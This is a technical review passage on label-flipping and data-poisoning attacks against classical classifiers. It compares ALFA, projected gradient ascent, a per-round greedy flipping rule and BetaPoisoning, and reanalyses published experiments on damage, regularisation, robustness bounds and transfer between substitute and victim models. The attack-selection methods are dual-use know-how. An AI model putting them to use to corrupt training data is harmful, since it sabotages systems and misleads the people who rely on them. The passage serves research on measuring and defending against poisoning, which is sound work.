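*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) avoids differentiating the trained classifier by attacking the training process. In its setting, several workers supply training examples, and a server averages the resulting gradients and updates the model in rounds. The attacker controls a share k of the examples in each round and may flip the labels of a share b of those. The attacker sees the current weights and chooses new flips every round.

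For logistic regression, flipping label i adds y_i x_i / N to the average gradient of a batch of N examples. Yang and colleagues use the same constant shift for preference data. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker picks a reference direction Δ and tries to minimize its inner product with the poisoned gradient. In an untargeted attack, Δ is the clean gradient, and a negative inner product means that a small update raises the loss on the clean batch. To steer the model towards chosen weights, the attacker sets Δ to those weights minus the current ones.

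Each flip changes the inner product by y_i (Δ·x_i)/N, whatever the other flips are. The attacker therefore calculates this number for every example they control and flips the labels with the most negative values, up to the budget. With more than two classes, the attacker also picks the new label that lowers the inner product most. Because the effects are additive, no other choice within the budget gives a lower inner product in that round.

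This guarantee does not cover the whole run. The attacker wants a high loss on clean data at the end of training, and the flips in one round change the weights from which all later rounds continue. A set of flips that looks worse now may lead to weights where later flips do more harm. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi acknowledge this and call their objective a tractable one-step surrogate. The untargeted rule also cannot rank flips when the clean gradient is zero, the same problem ALFA-CR and PGA have at the clean labels.

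They tested the rule on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, training for 200 epochs and averaging six runs. The rule reduced accuracy much more than random flips at the same budget. An earlier version of the paper reported that flipping 5% of the labels lowered accuracy by 10 to 19% in the ten-class tasks. The attack also worked on a small neural network, where the constant shift holds only in the last layer.

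For the same overall share of flipped labels, kb, an attacker could do more damage by controlling more examples and flipping a smaller part of them than by controlling fewer and flipping a larger part. This would fit the rule, since a larger k gives the attacker more examples to choose from. If the features aren't scaled, examples with long feature vectors can dominate the ranking, which can narrow the advantage over random flips.

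The rule assumes the server takes a plain average, but it also did damage when the server used the median of each coordinate or discarded the highest and lowest 10% of values. In those cases it did nearly as much damage as Little-is-Enough, an attack in which malicious workers submit invented gradients. The poisoned gradients were also hard to recognise by size, because their average length was within 3% of that of the honest ones.

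A 5% budget here applies to each round, whereas in the bilevel problem the attacker corrupts a stored dataset only once. The labels return to their original values after each round, so the attacker can flip a different 5% every time in response to what the model has learned. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker without access to the weights could train a local model and apply the rule to that, but they expect this to be less effective.

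The table compares the three methods.

| | ALFA-CR | Projected gradient ascent | Per-round greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim models | SVMs with any kernel | SVM, logistic regression, least-squares SVM, and kernel SVMs with a finite or approximated feature space | Logistic regression trained on averaged gradients; also tried on a small neural network |
| What it differentiates | The SVM's solution, with the three groups of points fixed | w = Σ α_i y′_i x_i, with every α_i fixed | The training loss at the current weights |
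| Cost per step | One SVM training and one linear system | One training and a sort | One pass over the controlled examples and a sort |
| Guarantee | None | None | Lowest possible inner product in each round, with plain averaging |

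## How much damage do optimised flips do, and is the bilevel problem worth solving?

The main experiments on these attacks date from 2012 to 2018. In all of them, the attacker knows the training data and the learner, but the experiments differ widely in training set size, the share of labels flipped and the data used to measure the damage. The table shows three of them. "Furthest" means flipping the points furthest from the clean boundary, which requires no optimisation.

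| Experiment | Training points | Labels flipped | Error before | Error after simpler flips | Error after optimised flips | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, artificial data | 100 | 20% | 1.8% | 1.9% (random), 9.5% (furthest) | 21.8% (ALFA) | 800 new points |
| Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, artificial data | 200 | 10% | 2.25% | 5.5% (best of ten random sets), 4.9% (furthest) | 4.9% (ALFA), 10% (correlated clusters) | 800 new points |
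| Zhao and colleagues, W8a data | 10,000 | 30% | 10% | Below 70% (best of 50 random sets) | 70% (PGA) | The training set |

### Two small experiments that seem to disagree

ALFA added 20 percentage points of error on artificial data in 2012 but only 2.6 points in the later paper, although the two experiments look very similar. Both used 20 flips against a linear SVM with C = 1, on classes that a straight line separates well.

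Part of the difference comes from the set-up. The later training set was twice as large, so 20 flips changed only 10% of its labels, and the data came from another source. The furthest-first rule, which is the same in both papers, also did less damage in the later one, adding 2.6 points of error instead of 7.7. But ALFA's effect fell more sharply, by a factor of almost eight compared with three for furthest-first.

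The rest probably comes from ALFA's search. In the later experiment, ALFA and the furthest-first rule each caused 39 mistakes on 800 test points. ALFA's first round makes much the same flips as that rule, so the search may have made no progress after that round. Correlated clusters caused 80 mistakes with the same budget, so ALFA failed to find a much better set of flips.

The best of ten random sets caused 44 mistakes, five more than ALFA. On a single training set, that difference is too small to show that random flips are better. The 44 mistakes are also not comparable with the 1.9% for random flips in 2012, because picking the best of ten draws is a crude form of optimisation.

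No attack was best in every case. With an RBF kernel on the same data, ALFA-tilt did the most damage, raising the error to 16.4%, compared with 11.9% for correlated clusters and 10.4% for ALFA. On classes separated by a parabola, correlated clusters raised the error of an RBF SVM from 2.5% to 21.75%, and ALFA raised it to 14.6%. A linear SVM already had an error of 25.5% on the parabolic classes without an attack, and no attack raised it above 27.5%.

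Random flips sometimes did damage too. In the 2012 experiment on the parabolic pattern, flipping 20% of the labels at random raised the error of an RBF SVM from 5.1% to 9.4%, while ALFA raised it to 40.8%.

### Results on real data

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert also measured how many labels an attacker has to flip before the error on a balanced test set reaches 50%, the level of guessing. They used ten public data sets, with 800 test points from each, and averaged the results over 60 repetitions. With 200 training points, the averages across the ten data sets are:

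| Victim | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 41.6% | 70.8% | 27.5% | 27.3% |
| SVM with RBF kernel | 26.9% | 62.9% | 17.2% | 11.0% |

Against the linear SVM, ALFA is hardly better than the furthest-first rule. It needs fewer flips on five data sets, more on four, and the same number on one. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert write that ALFA needs fewer flips than the other strategies for both kernels, but their figures show a consistent advantage only for the RBF kernel. They also report that ALFA's advantage over furthest-first is largest at small budgets, which a 50% threshold does not measure.

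Some of the low figures for the RBF kernel reflect poor classifiers. On the covtype data set, ALFA needed to flip only 2.2% of the labels. But the error scales on the charts for covtype and two other data sets start at 35%, which suggests that those classifiers were already inaccurate before the attack.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues took 500 training points and 500 test points from each of five data sets and chose C by cross-validation. With 20% of the labels flipped, their four attacks raised the error to nearly 50%, while random, nearest-first and furthest-first flips hardly reached 30%. They add that furthest-first flips worked rather well against linear SVMs, so the gap is mostly evidence about the RBF kernel. With that kernel, the correlated-clusters attack raised the error to almost 50% on two of the data sets. On two others, ALFA and ALFA-tilt did about as much damage as correlated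 clusters with far less computation.

Paudice and colleagues tested greedy retraining on a linear classifier with the hinge loss. Flipping 20 of 100 training labels multiplied the test error by 2.8 on breast-cancer data, 6.0 on images of the digits 1 and 7, and 4.5 on spam, averaged over ten random splits. These ratios depend heavily on the starting error. A rise from 1% to 6% is sixfold but reduces accuracy less than a rise from 10% to 28%. The experiment also had no random flips for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from choosing the flips well. The digit images have 784 features, far more than the 100 training points, so a linear classifier can usually fit any labelling of those points, including the attacker's.

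Zhao and colleagues report the largest effect, on W8a, where PGA cut an SVM's accuracy from 90% to 30%. This was the best of 50 runs, and they measured accuracy on the training set, where a flipped point counts as a mistake whenever the SVM learns its false label. But only 30% of the points were flipped, so at least 40% of all the points must be unflipped and still misclassified.

The 70% error that PGA reached is the upper limit for a learner that minimises the number of training mistakes. The clean classifier gets 10% of the original labels wrong, so it gets at most 40% wrong after the attack flips 30% of them. The learner would replace it only with a classifier that makes no more mistakes on the attacked labels, and such a classifier gets at most 40% + 30% = 70% of the original labels wrong. An SVM can exceed this limit because it minimises the hinge loss instead of the number of mistakes.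 In the six-point example, the limit would be 67%, yet flipping a third of the labels reverses every prediction.

More recent evaluations have often found much less damage, apparently because they used flips that were not optimised. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 5% of the labels of handwritten digits lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for logistic regression, 2.75 points for a linear SVM and about half a point for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Flipping 10% lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 4.15 points.

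In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), an SVM's accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong. This would be very surprising with two classes and random flips, because most examples would carry the opposite label. With many classes, the correct label can remain the most common label within each true class even when most labels are wrong. The paper concludes that SVMs are remarkably robust to label flipping, but this may not hold for flips chosen for their combined effect.

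### An attack that avoids the bilevel problem

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Hammer and the Nut* that an attacker can poison a linear classifier without solving a bilevel problem. Biggio had helped to develop several of the bilevel attacks.

Their method, BetaPoisoning, adds new points to the training set. The attacker picks a class, finds a place where its examples are dense, and adds a point there with the wrong label. To estimate the density at a candidate point x_p, the method averages

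exp(−||x_p − x||² / h)

over examples x of that class, where h is the average distance between pairs of them. These examples come from a separate data set, so the attacker does not need the victim's training data. Nor does the method ever train the victim model.

BetaPoisoning also reduces the number of variables, by building each new point as a weighted sum of a few randomly chosen examples and adjusting only the weights, using gradient ascent. Cinà and colleagues found that 15 examples were enough for digit images with 784 pixels, and that 30 worked best for colour photographs with 3,072 values.

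The experiments compared BetaPoisoning with a 2012 bilevel attack on SVMs, a later version for logistic regression, and flipping the labels of randomly chosen points. They used two pairs of digits, with 400 training images per pair, and two pairs of object classes from CIFAR-10, with 300 per pair. Over five runs, BetaPoisoning lowered test accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks, and sometimes more when the victim was weakly regularised. It was also much faster. The table gives the average time needed to produce the poisoned points, which make up 20% of the final training set, with C = 1.

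| Victim and data | Bilevel attack | BetaPoisoning |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, digits 4 and 0 | 123 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Logistic regression, digits 4 and 0 | 261 seconds | 11 seconds |
| SVM, frogs and ships | 116 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Logistic regression, frogs and ships | 4.7 hours | 9 seconds |

These results do not apply directly to label flipping, because a label flipper cannot choose the features. But a flip also removes a correctly labelled example. In an SVM with a very small C, where w = C · Σ y′_i x_i, one flip has the same effect as adding two copies of the point with the wrong label.

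The time saved would also be smaller. The bilevel attacks spend much of their time optimising the features of each new point, which a label flipper does not do, and ALFA already takes only seconds on a few hundred points.

For label flipping, the furthest-first rule is stronger evidence for Cinà and colleagues' argument. It trains a single classifier and sorts the points, and on average it did as well as ALFA against linear SVMs on the ten real data sets. However, it chooses points at the edge of a class, whereas BetaPoisoning chooses them in the dense part. Cinà and colleagues did not test a version of their rule that flips existing labels in dense regions.

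### What a cheap attack cannot show

An attack that takes little compute gives only a lower bound on the damage the best attack can do, so if it fails, a better one might still succeed. A heuristic may be enough for an attacker, but someone who wants to know how bad an attack could get needs the maximum damage or an upper bound on it.

The bilevel attacks in Cinà and colleagues' comparison did not establish the worst case either. Cinà and colleagues describe them as exact, but they are gradient methods that can stop at a local optimum. A heuristic sometimes beat them, which suggests that they did, although another possible reason is that they maximised the loss on validation data while the comparison used accuracy on test data. The experiments therefore compare two approximations.

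In theory, the best place for poison can be the edge of the allowed range rather than a dense region. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) derives the optimal attack for a simple case with one feature and two bell-shaped classes of equal size and spread. The learner uses the hinge loss and can choose the offset, but the weight must be +1 or −1. The attacker can add points anywhere between −u and u. Under mild conditions, an optimal attack puts all its points at −u and u, with the wrong label at each end. This placement is closer to the furthest-first rule than to BetaPoisoning.

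A larger experiment gives some idea of how much optimisation adds. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) attacked logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits. They split the full training set into 42,000 images for training and 18,000 for validation. The attacker could add poisoned points equal to 3% of the training set. Clean accuracy was 92.35%.

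| Attack | Accuracy lost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule for changing labels | 1.52 points | None |
| Min-max | 2.55 points | 0.7 hours |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 points | 27 hours |
| Improved min-max | 2.79 points | 19 hours |
| Total gradient descent ascent (TGDA) | 2.79 points | 1.1 hours |

The min-max attack avoids the bilevel problem by giving the attacker and the learner the same loss, which the attacker maximises and the learner minimises. It still did 91% as much damage as the best attacks. Lu and colleagues' TGDA keeps the attacker's and learner's objectives separate and accounts for how the trained weights respond to the poison.

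The fixed rule for changing labels was a weak baseline. It replaces each digit y with 10 − y, which leaves every 5 unchanged and turns 0 into 10, which is not a valid label. A better rule might have come closer to the optimised attacks. Optimisation had a much larger advantage against neural networks, where the fixed rule did at most 0.05 points of damage and TGDA did 1.1 to 1.5.

Lu and colleagues also found that small samples can exaggerate the danger. With the poison held at 3%, two earlier attacks became less effective as the number of training images of the digits 1 and 7 grew. The 2012 label-flipping experiments show a similar pattern for the RBF kernel. On average, ALFA needed to flip 8.0% of the labels to reach 50% error with 100 training points, and 12.6% with 300. For linear SVMs, however, it needed slightly fewer flips with the larger training set, 26.0% compared with 29.5%.

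### How regularisation changes the damage

Cinà and colleagues found that classifiers with C = 100, which fit false labels more closely, lost more accuracy than those with C = 1. Lowering C may reduce this loss, but it can also make the classifier worse when there is no attack.

*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) studied this trade-off for logistic regression on three pairs of image classes, with 5,000 training images each. The attacker could replace up to 35% of the training images. It started from training images with flipped labels and optimised their pixels, which makes this attack stronger than label flipping alone. The results are averages over ten random splits.

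Without regularisation, the attack greatly increased the test error. It was also very effective when the learner had chosen the regularisation strength by cross-validation on clean data and then kept it fixed. Very strong regularisation limited the increase in error, but the classifier was then less accurate when there was no attack, especially on the photographs.

The best compromise was to choose the regularisation strength again after the attack, using a small set of trusted examples. The error then rose only moderately, and accuracy on clean data was about as good as without regularisation. As the share of poisoned data grew, this procedure selected stronger regularisation, up to a point. A larger trusted set did not always help, because the attacker in these experiments also knew the trusted examples and could optimise against them.

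Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that attacks computed for a fixed setting exaggerate what the attacker can do. This may also be true of the label-flipping experiments. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert kept C at 1, and Xiao, Biggio and colleagues selected one value for each data set and kernel. A learner could have adjusted C after the attack, but would have needed trusted labels to tell reliably which value was best.

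Regularisation does not help against some sets of flips. In the six-point example, flipping the points at 4 and −3 reverses every prediction whatever the value of C, because a smaller C shrinks w without changing its sign. With more features, regularisation can help by limiting how far a few unusual points turn the boundary.

### Why some data sets are harder to poison

Suya and colleagues compared four strong attacks on linear SVMs and logistic regression, each adding points equal to 3% of the training set. The attacks usually did similar damage on the same data set, but the damage varied greatly between data sets.

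To explain this, they measured three quantities along the direction of the clean weight vector. Separation is the distance between the two classes' averages. Spread is the standard deviation within the classes. Size is the length of the range where the attacker can place points. The table gives their results for SVMs, using the most damaging attack on each data set. Dogfish contains images of dogs and fish, Enron contains emails, and Adult contains census records.

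| Data set | Error before | Added error, in points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without points near the boundary | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

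Classes that are far apart and compact are harder to poison, and so are data sets that leave the attacker little room. The clean error is a poor guide. Removing the emails nearest the boundary lowered the clean error on Enron to 0.2%, but the attack then added slightly more error than before. Adult had by far the highest clean error and was among the most robust. (For the two ratios, Suya and colleagues used only test points that the clean model classified correctly, which matters mainly for Adult.)

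Seven data sets, two of them nearly the same, can show only a correlation, but Suya and colleagues have some further evidence that the relationship is causal. When they gradually changed one factor for the digits 1 and 7 and kept the other fixed, the damage also changed gradually. Their theory for one feature shows that separation can either reduce or increase the damage. Well-separated classes make the classifier harder to reverse, but they produce more errors if the attacker does reverse it.

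The Enron result may have little bearing on label flipping. Separation was only 1% of the available range, so an attacker could add emails far outside the genuine data. A label flipper can only relabel existing emails, so their distance from the boundary matters more.

Suya and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the damage, and the idea behind it works for flips too. After an attack, the learner could always keep the clean classifier, so the minimum of the new training objective cannot be higher than the clean classifier's value on the poisoned data. With the hinge loss, every mistake costs at least 1. If the attacker flips only points that the clean SVM classifies correctly, the number of mistakes on the original training labels is therefore at most

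J(ŵ)/C + Σ (2 + m_i)

where J(ŵ) is the clean training objective, m_i is a point's margin under the clean SVM, and the sum runs over the flipped points. Each flipped point adds up to 1 for a mistake on its own original label and 1 + m_i for the hinge loss of the clean classifier on its false label.

For example, if 10,000 training points have J(ŵ)/C = 300 and no margin above 3, an attacker who flips 200 labels can cause at most 300 + 200 × 5 = 1,300 mistakes, or 13% of the training set. This bound holds whichever 200 labels the attacker flips, and computing it requires training only the clean SVM. The bound is useless when some points lie very far from the boundary. In the six-point example with C = 1, it is 11.5 mistakes, which is more than the number of points.

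## Do flips chosen for one model harm another?

An attacker who does not know which model the victim will train can choose flips for a substitute model and hope that they harm the real one too. Zhao and colleagues tested this in 2017 and, to their knowledge, were the first to study transfer in any poisoning attack. Earlier work had looked at transfer only in evasion attacks, which alter an input so that a trained model misclassifies it.

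### Five substitutes and eight victims

Zhao and colleagues used projected gradient ascent (PGA) to compute availability attacks against five substitute models. Three were linear: the SVM, logistic regression and the least-squares SVM. The other two were SVMs with a polynomial kernel and an RBF kernel. They then trained eight victim models on each set of flipped labels. Five of the victims were of the same types as the substitutes, and the other three were:

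- a decision tree, which classifies an input by a series of tests on single features
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar training points
- naive Bayes, which estimates how each feature is distributed within each class and combines the features as if they were independent

The experiment used three public data sets: Australian (690 credit applications with 14 features), Spambase (4,601 emails with 57 features) and Skin (5,000 pixels with three features). The budget was 30% of the labels, or 207, 1,380 and 1,500 flips respectively. Zhao and colleagues again kept the best of 50 runs for each attack.

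The table gives the accuracy of each victim on Skin, in per cent. Each row is one set of flips.

| Flips chosen for | SVM | Logistic regression | Least-squares SVM | Polynomial SVM | RBF SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 56 | 59 | 58 | 59 | 58 | 71 | 70 | 56 |
| Logistic regression | 57 | 59 | 57 | 61 | 78 | 70 | 70 | 56 |
| Least-squares SVM | 46 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 46 | 67 | 69 | 46 |
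| Polynomial SVM | 90 | 60 | 69 | 52 | 77 | 69 | 75 | 45 |
| RBF SVM | 94 | 90 | 88 | 91 | 38 | 76 | 69 | 58 |

Zhao and colleagues report that flips significantly damage models of the type they were chosen for, and that flips chosen for one linear model do comparable damage to another. Flips chosen for linear models also transfer well to nonlinear models, but flips chosen for nonlinear models transfer badly to linear ones. They point to the bottom row of the table, where flips chosen for the RBF SVM cut its accuracy to 38% but leave the linear SVM at 94%. They conclude that linear models make better substitutes.

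The next table averages the accuracies on all three data sets, leaving out the decision tree, nearest neighbour and naive Bayes.

| Flips chosen for | Victim | Australian | Spambase | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear model | The same model | 39% | 48% | 55% |
| A linear model | Another linear model | 51% | 50% | 55% |
| A linear model | A nonlinear model | 58% | 63% | 59% |
| A nonlinear model | The same model | 54% | 65% | 45% |
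| A nonlinear model | The other nonlinear model | 60% | 79% | 84% |
| A nonlinear model | A linear model | 70% | 78% | 82% |

These averages support the main conclusion, but they also show that flips chosen for one nonlinear model do little harm to the other. On Spambase and Skin, they harm the other nonlinear model no more than they harm linear models. The victims' linearity therefore can't be the only reason these flips transfer poorly.

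Some large differences don't show in the averages. On Australian, the least-squares SVM's accuracy falls to 25% under flips chosen for it, but only to 42% and 48% under flips chosen for the other two linear models. Transfer from linear to nonlinear models can also be poor. On Skin, the RBF SVM has 78% accuracy under flips chosen for logistic regression, 40 points higher than under flips chosen for the RBF SVM itself.

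### What the accuracies measure

Zhao and colleagues do not state which points they used for the accuracies in these tables, but they probably used the training set. They define the test set for an availability attack as the training points with every label reversed, and the attacker wants the victim to score highly on it. A victim that gets 38% of the original labels right gets 62% of the reversed ones right, so either accuracy can be calculated from the other. They also used the training set for their chart of an SVM's accuracy at different budgets. The rest of this section assumes that they used it for the tables too.

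A victim that learns every label in its training data, including the flipped 30%, has 70% accuracy on the training points when scored against the original labels. A victim with lower accuracy must also misclassify points that the attacker didn't flip. For the RBF SVM, whose accuracy is 38%, these make up at least 32% of all training points. A victim with accuracy above 70% predicts the original label for at least some of the flipped points.

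This matters most for flexible models such as the RBF SVM, whose accuracy on the training set may fall by 30 points without its predictions changing for many other inputs. When the accuracy of a linear classifier with three or 14 features falls to 50%, however, its boundary must have moved a long way. Under flips chosen for linear models, the nonlinear victims have an average accuracy of 58% to 63%, 7 to 12 points below the reference level. The evidence for transfer between linear models is therefore stronger than for transfer from linear to nonlinear ones.

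### When another model's flips do more damage

On the Skin dataset, flips chosen for the least-squares SVM reduce the ordinary SVM's accuracy to 46%, while flips chosen for the ordinary SVM reduce it only to 56%. PGA therefore did not find the most damaging flips for the ordinary SVM, since another set of the same size did more damage.

The five substitutes and three data sets give 15 cases in which a model faces its own flips. In seven of them, flips chosen for some other model do more damage. The difference is only one or two points in three of these cases, which may mean nothing. The other four are larger:

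| Data set | Victim | Accuracy under its own flips | Lowest accuracy under another model's flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | SVM | 56% | 46% (least-squares SVM) |
| Skin | Logistic regression | 59% | 52% (least-squares SVM) |
| Australian | RBF SVM | 55% | 49% (SVM and logistic regression) |
| Spambase | Polynomial SVM | 76% | 62% (SVM) |

The attacker's objective may be partly responsible, because the flips that maximise PGA's cosine need not cause the most mistakes. Zhao and colleagues do not state whether the best of 50 runs is the one with the highest cosine or the lowest accuracy. If it is the one with the lowest accuracy, all 50 runs against the SVM on Skin missed a much better set of flips, which the same algorithm found while attacking a different model.

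The search could well go wrong in this way, because PGA's estimated gradient is zero for every training point with α_i = 0. An SVM usually has many such points, while a least-squares SVM has almost none. However, the least-squares SVM is not always the better model to attack, since on Australian and Spambase, flips chosen for the SVM lower its accuracy by 13 and 8 points more, respectively, than flips chosen for the least-squares SVM.

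A model's accuracy under the flips chosen for it does not measure how much damage a well-informed attacker could do. An attacker who knows the victim model can train a copy of it on each of the five sets of flips and use the most harmful set. On Skin, this alone would lower the SVM's accuracy from 56% to 46%. When transferred flips do about as much damage as the flips chosen for the victim, it may be partly because the victim's flips were poorly chosen.

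### Weak transfer or a weak attack?

Flips chosen for a substitute may leave a victim unharmed because they transfer poorly or because they do little harm even to the substitute. The next table separates these causes for the two nonlinear models. The last column uses the same flips as the third, so a large gap between them indicates poor transfer. The fourth column shows how much the most damaging of the three attacks chosen for linear models harmed the nonlinear model.

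| Model | Data set | Its accuracy under its own flips | Its accuracy under the best linear-model flips | Accuracy of the three linear models under its flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial SVM | Australian | 53% | 59% | 55–68% |
| Polynomial SVM | Spambase | 76% | 62% | 73–74% |
| Polynomial SVM | Skin | 52% | 50% | 60–90% |
| RBF SVM | Australian | 55% | 49% | 69–82% |
| RBF SVM | Spambase | 54% | 55% | 81–83% |
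| RBF SVM | Skin | 38% | 46% | 88–94% |

PGA failed to find good flips for the polynomial SVM on Spambase. The flips it chose left that model at 76%, whereas flips chosen for the ordinary SVM took it to 62%, so the polynomial SVM was not especially robust. The flips chosen for the polynomial SVM also did slightly more damage to the linear models than to the polynomial SVM itself. These results are weak evidence about transfer, but they raise the Spambase averages for nonlinear substitutes in the earlier table.

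The RBF SVM is a much clearer case. On all three data sets, the flips chosen for it did substantial damage to the RBF SVM itself and much less to the linear models. On Spambase, for example, they left the RBF SVM at 54% and every linear model above 80%, a gap that a poor search can't explain.

On Australian and Skin, flips chosen for the polynomial SVM had very uneven effects on the linear victims. On Australian, they reduced the least-squares SVM to 55%, almost as low as the polynomial SVM, but left the other two linear models at 67% and 68%. On Skin, they reduced logistic regression to 60% but left the linear SVM at 90%. The evidence that nonlinear models make poor substitutes therefore comes mainly from the RBF kernel.

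Transfer may also depend on the kernel settings. Zhao and colleagues used C = 1, a polynomial of degree 2 and an RBF parameter γ of 0.1 in their illustration with 100 artificial points, but they do not give the settings for the transfer tables. γ determines how quickly the similarity between two points falls with distance. If γ is large, a flipped point influences only the area close to it, and if γ is very small, the RBF SVM can behave almost like a linear classifier. Another choice of γ might have produced flips that transfer much better.

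The table also supports using a linear substitute against a nonlinear victim. In three of the six rows, the best flips chosen for a linear model did more damage than flips chosen for the victim itself, and in a fourth they came within one point. But the attacker would have to know which linear model to use. The ordinary SVM was the best choice against both nonlinear victims on Spambase, and the least-squares SVM was the best against both on Skin. A wrong choice can make the attack much weaker. Against the RBF SVM on Skin, flips chosen for logistic regression left the accuracy 32 points higher than flips chosen for the least-squares SVM did.

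### Victims that may only have memorised the labels

The nearest-neighbour results look different from all the others. The classifier's accuracy is between 69% and 71% in 14 of the 15 combinations of substitute and data set, and 75% in the remaining one. Under the same flips, the linear SVM's accuracy ranges from 40% to 94%.

Memorisation would explain this. Zhao and colleagues trained the classifier with MATLAB's default settings, which use a single neighbour, according to *Classification Using Nearest Neighbors* in MathWorks' documentation. The nearest training point to any training input is the input itself, so the classifier returns the label that point had during training. It therefore gets exactly the flipped points wrong, and its accuracy is 70% whichever points are flipped.

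In the six-point example, flipping the labels at 4 and −3 reverses a linear classifier, while flipping those at 1 and −1 changes none of its predictions. A one-neighbour classifier gets four of the six points right after either pair of flips. However, after the flips at 4 and −3, it misclassifies every new input above 3 or below −2.5, and none in between. Accuracy on the training points cannot show how many new inputs fall in those regions.

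Accuracy on new data would probably have varied more. Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels*, derived limits for the error of a one-neighbour classifier when every training label flips at random with probability η. (Gao is also one of the authors of the transfer experiment.) As the training set grows, the expected error on new points lies between

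η + (1 − 2η)R and η + 2(1 − 2η)R

where R is the error of the best possible classifier. With η = 0.3 and R = 10%, the error is between 34% and 38%, which means an accuracy of 62% to 66%. PGA's flips are not random, so the formula is only a guide. Still, random flips would leave the accuracy on new data close to 70% only where the best possible classifier makes almost no mistakes, and that would have to be true of all three data sets.

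The exception, 75%, comes from the polynomial SVM's flips on Skin. Skin has only three features, so some pixels may have identical values. If the attacker flips one of them and not its duplicate, the classifier may return the duplicate's original label. PGA might also have flipped fewer than 30% of the labels in that run, since the budget is only an upper limit.

A nearest-neighbour classifier that used more neighbours would have been a better test. Gao and colleagues prove that, when labels in both classes flip at the same random rate, the error approaches that of the best possible classifier as the training set and the number of neighbours grow, provided the share of the data used as neighbours shrinks to zero. This happens because correctly labelled neighbours outvote the mislabelled ones. Flips chosen by an attacker may be harder to outvote. In the illustration with 100 artificial points,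 the flipped points formed two clusters, where many of a point's neighbours would have false labels.

The decision trees may have memorised most of their labels too. By default, MATLAB allows a leaf, the end of a branch, to contain a single training point, and it can split any group of at least ten. In an example on radar data in MathWorks' *Improving Classification Trees and Regression Trees*, a default tree misclassified 1.1% of its training points but 10.5% of unseen points. A tree that fits all but 4% of the attacked labels must be between 66% and 74% accurate on the original ones. Twelve of the 15 results for decision trees are in that range. The others, 62%, 64% and 76%, would require the tree to misfit up to 8% of its labels.

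This explanation is an inference. It assumes that the accuracies were measured on the training points, and it relies on documentation for later versions of MATLAB than the R2016b release used in the experiment. If it is right, the nearest-neighbour results are not evidence of transfer, and the decision-tree results are weak evidence at best.

### Naive Bayes as a test of transfer

Naive Bayes can't memorise individual labels in this way, because it keeps only a summary of each feature in each class. Zhao and colleagues did not compute any attack against naive Bayes, but the flips they chose for linear models reduced its accuracy to between 33% and 39% on Australian and Spambase, and to between 46% and 56% on Skin. At 33% accuracy, at least 37% of all points are unflipped and misclassified.

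Zhao and colleagues report that, for the three victims they did not use as substitutes, the five sets of flips transfer similarly on Australian and Skin, but flips chosen using linear substitutes transfer significantly better on Spambase. The results above also explain nearly all of this finding. The table shows those victims' accuracies on Spambase.

| Flips chosen for | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour | Naive Bayes |
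|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 68% | 70% | 35% |
| Logistic regression | 69% | 70% | 33% |
| Least-squares SVM | 68% | 69% | 36% |
| Polynomial SVM | 70% | 70% | 61% |
| RBF SVM | 71% | 71% | 78% |

The substitute makes a large difference only for naive Bayes. The similar results on the other two data sets are less informative than they seem, because a victim model that memorises its labels reacts the same way to every set of flips.

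Flips chosen for an RBF SVM can also harm naive Bayes. On Australian, they reduced its accuracy to 48%, while the linear SVM stayed at 82%. On Skin, the flips chosen for the polynomial SVM harmed naive Bayes more than any other set did, reducing its accuracy to 45%, while the linear SVM stayed at 90%. A substitute that works badly against one victim may therefore work well against another.

### What the experiment left out

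The experiment varied only the type of model. The substitute and the victim used the same training points and features, so the experiment did not test an attacker who has only a sample of similar data or who does not know the victim's features. A spammer may know which emails a filter learns from without knowing how the filter turns them into numbers, and flips that look extreme in one set of features may look ordinary in another.

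The transfer tables have no row for clean labels, so readers cannot calculate how much accuracy each victim lost. The 94% for the SVM on Skin suggests that its flips had little effect, but 82% on Australian, or 69% for the least-squares SVM on the same data, is harder to interpret. The tables also have no row for random flips, which Zhao and colleagues used only as a baseline in their separate tests of PGA against an SVM. Such a row would show whether the RBF SVM's flips harm linear models any more than random flips do. It would also test the memorisation explanation, which predicts about 70% for nearest neighbour under random flips as well.

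Each accuracy comes from the one run out of 50 that worked best against the substitute, and has no error bars. Differences of a few points between substitutes may therefore be due to chance, and the 50 runs could have been used to measure this. Other runs may also have transferred better than the one chosen.

All the transfer results are for availability attacks with one large budget. The only evidence on integrity attacks comes from the illustration with 100 artificial points, in which the flips for the five models were very similar, and Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign of transfer. However, they gave all five attacks the same target boundary, so some similarity was to be expected, whereas in an availability attack each substitute has its own target. They also did not report training one model on the flips chosen for another.

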